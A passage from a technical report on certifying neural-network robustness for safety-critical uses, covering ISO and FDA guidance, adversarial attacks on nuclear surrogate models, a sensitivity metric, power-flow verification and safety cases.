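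The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview, and part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. Both parts help a developer choose and document a method, but they don't set a pass mark for every application. Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* uses part 1's definition of robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No one can test "any circumstances", so a developer has to replace the phrase with a definite threat model.

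Awadid and Robert describe how the French research programme Confiance.ai does this. The requirement states the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of disturbance. An engineer then takes four steps:

1. Choose a disturbance that matches a physical cause, such as blur for camera vibration or missing pixel lines for a sensor fault.
2. Apply it to the test data at the stated intensity.
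3. Measure how far the model's performance falls from its normal level.
4. Compare the difference with the permitted maximum.

If the model narrowly fails, the engineer may reduce the intensity until it passes. The result is a useful measure of what the model tolerates, but doesn't show that it meets the original requirement. If vibration in the vehicle blurs images by four pixels, a pass at three pixels is not enough. Awadid and Robert also accept formal proofs, but note that the model's complexity or the data's dimension can rule them out. Confiance.ai tried the testing process on industrial tasks such as weld inspection, but the results are confidential.

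### Driving and medicine

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, a publicly available specification that ranks below a full international standard. It gives carmakers a framework for deriving an AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's hazards, and for arguing that the component meets them. A robustness certificate could be evidence in that argument, but a single pass mark would make little sense for functions as different as parking assistance and emergency braking.

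Such an argument also has to state where the vehicle may drive, because a network's accuracy can fall in another country. Ladner and colleagues report that a traffic-sign network in the verification competition correctly classifies 96.45% of German signs, 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs. Although the test included only sign types that the countries share with Germany, the error rate is more than three times as high in Belgium and about five times as high in China. The competition's robustness properties concern changes of 1 to 15 per pixel value around German test images, so proving all of them would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

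In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers test a device on data that represent its intended patients, report results for subgroups and plan how to monitor performance after release. It mentions manipulated inputs as a cybersecurity risk but does not require a certified radius for approval. In medical submissions, "sensitivity" usually means the share of sick patients whom a test detects, which is unrelated to the sensitivity metrics in this report.

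As with the distant traffic light, an l2 certificate for a medical image can cover a change that should alter the answer. A lesion that changes a 4 by 4 pixel patch of a greyscale scan by a fifth of the brightness range has an l2 length of 0.8, so a certificate of radius 1 for "healthy" would also cover the scan with the lesion. Before choosing a radius, a manufacturer would have to ask clinicians for the smallest and faintest finding that the device must detect.

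### Altered inputs in a nuclear surrogate model

Power plant operators are interested in surrogate models, networks that approximate a slow physical simulation in milliseconds. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested four surrogates of a heat exchanger, which transfers heat to a flowing fluid. Each surrogate had 102 inputs: the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. The surrogates predicted pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. Their relative errors on unaltered test data were only 1.3% to 1.5%.

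Roy and colleagues then used a gradient-free search algorithm to replace up to ten inputs with other values within one standard deviation of the training average. An attack counted as successful if it changed the predicted field by more than 30% of the field's original l2 norm. Attacks that altered three inputs succeeded in 94.5% of test cases on S-DeepONet, the most vulnerable model, and in 13.1% to 25.2% on the others. Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded in 1.0% of cases.

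These figures measure the change from the model's own earlier prediction, not the error compared with the true physics, so some of the change is correct behaviour. For example, the attacker can raise an inlet speed of 4.0 metres per second to 4.77. In turbulent flow, pressure loss grows roughly with the square of speed, so a perfect simulator would also predict a pressure loss about 42% higher. A false sensor reading would still mislead the operator, but making the model less sensitive to speed would also make it less accurate. For all models except S-DeepONet, every successful attack on a single input changed either the speed or the temperature.

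The clearest fault in a model is that S-DeepONet, which processes the heat values in sequence, gives the last few far too much influence on the result. When attacks changed three or more inputs, 40% to 51% of the successful ones on this model altered only heat values.

The attacks that Roy and colleagues call undetectable evade detection mainly when they alter a single input. All successful single-input attacks passed a statistical check on the model's output, but with three or more altered inputs, only 0% to 28% passed. Changes to the heat values may also be visible in the input itself. The heat profile is a smooth curve that falls to zero at the end of the channel, whereas the attack's replacement values are at least 6,285 watts per square metre. A check that compares neighbouring readings would probably detect such a jump.

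### How well does the effective perturbation dimension predict vulnerability?

To explain why the models differ, Roy and colleagues introduce a sensitivity metric called the effective perturbation dimension. Let sᵢ be the l2 length of the change in the whole output per unit of change in input i, for very small changes. The metric is

d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²).

d_eff is roughly the number of inputs the model is sensitive to. If only one input matters, d_eff is 1. If two matter equally, it is (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2, and if all 102 do, it is 102. When d_eff is low, it should be easier to cause damage by altering just a few inputs.

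However, d_eff doesn't depend on how strong the sensitivity is, since doubling every sᵢ leaves it unchanged. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend using it together with the average sensitivity. A simple way to combine them is to divide the sum of all sensitivities by d_eff. This gives (s₁² + … + s_d²)/(s₁ + … + s_d), an average that gives more weight to the more sensitive inputs, so at least one input's sensitivity must equal or exceed it. The table compares this value, calculated from the reported averages, with the attack success rates, in per cent, at the 30% threshold.

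| Model | d_eff | Average sensitivity, × 10⁻³ | Combined, × 10⁻³ | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.3 | 30 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.8 | 19 | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 |
| MIMONet | 31.93 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 |

The combined score ranks the models correctly for attacks on one input. But at a threshold of 20%, S-DeepONet moves from second most to least vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 51.9%. With ten inputs and the 30% threshold, POD-DeepONet has both the lowest d_eff and the lowest attack success rate. Roy and colleagues explain that its output can only be a combination of 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far an attack can distort it.

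They call d_eff a "necessary but not sufficient" predictor, but four models are too few to establish even that. The metric describes slopes at the original input, while the attacks can move an input by several standard deviations. The metric could help an engineer decide which sensors to protect first, but it does not bound the error.

### Checking power-flow predictions against absolute limits

The power-flow benchmark in the verification competition avoids the problem of measuring change from an earlier prediction. Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Solving this problem exactly takes time, so researchers have trained networks to predict the solution from the demand at each point in the grid. Ladner and colleagues describe four limits that a verifier has to check for a whole range of demand:

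- The power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it.
- The flow on each line stays within the line's limits.
- Each generator's output stays within its capacity.
- The voltage at each point stays within its permitted range.

Networks rarely meet all these conditions exactly, so the benchmark allows violations within a small tolerance. The verifier has to prove that violations stay below this tolerance for every demand in the range.

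A correct prediction should change when demand changes, and these properties allow that as long as the grid stays within its limits. In the nuclear study, by contrast, even a perfect response to a change in speed could count as a successful attack. An engineer can also interpret a violation of these properties directly, for example as an overload on a particular line.

The benchmark does not yet show that a grid is safe. Its designers acknowledge that the changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws. They also adjusted the size of the changes and the tolerance until a simple attack no longer found violations easily, so the tolerances partly reflect the network's performance rather than the equipment's limits. To use such a proof, an operator would have to take the tolerance from the equipment's ratings and the range of demand changes from forecasts.

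The proof is useful for planning because it shows in advance that no demand in the range will produce a bad solution. A single prediction doesn't need a proof, because a program can calculate the violations directly and reject a bad solution.

### One item in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A robustness proof supports one step of that argument. It shows that if the disturbance stays within one limit, the output stays within another. Other evidence has to show that the disturbance does stay within its limit, that the undisturbed output is accurate enough, and that something else prevents harm if either assumption fails.

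The table gives an invented case for a remaining-life network. The airline replaces a bearing when its predicted life falls to 100 flight hours.

| Part of the case | Evidence | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use: one bearing type, known flight phases | Records of training and test data | New kinds of wear |
| Input monitoring: reject sensor errors above 5% | Tests with deliberately faulty sensors | Errors below 5% |
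| Robustness: errors up to 5% change the prediction by at most 20 hours | Proof for each input received | Mistakes on correct readings |
| Accuracy: predictions at most 60 hours too high | Tests on bearings run until they failed | Rare cases missing from the tests |
| Redundancy: regular manual inspection | Inspection records | Damage that inspectors cannot see |

When the prediction reaches 100 hours, the bearing should have at least 100 − 20 − 60 = 20 hours left. The robustness figure uses up part of a margin, as a manufacturing tolerance would. If the monitor misses a sensor error of 10%, the 20-hour limit no longer applies, so the calculation fails, although the proof is still valid. Maintenance planners can wait minutes for a result, which a car's camera system can rarely do, so a verifier can check each new input as well as the test set.

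Redundancy only helps if the backup fails for different reasons. Roy and colleagues suggest combining several types of surrogate, because attacks on one model often fail on another. Single-input attacks designed against S-DeepONet succeeded on the other models in only 2% to 6% of cases, but those designed against MIMONet and NOMAD succeeded in 9% to 36%. An engineer therefore can't multiply the models' failure rates as if they were independent. A second sensor would protect against a false speed reading, but a second network wouldn't, because two accurate models given the same false speed will produce the same wrong answer.

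How much evidence is needed also depends on how people use the output. EASA's September paper suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results. If people rely on the output without that check, the developer has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a developer can't claim a lower assurance level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

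They add that any change to the hardware or software that runs the model requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds. A robustness figure applies to one version of a network on one platform, so the operator has to check after every update whether the old proof is still valid.
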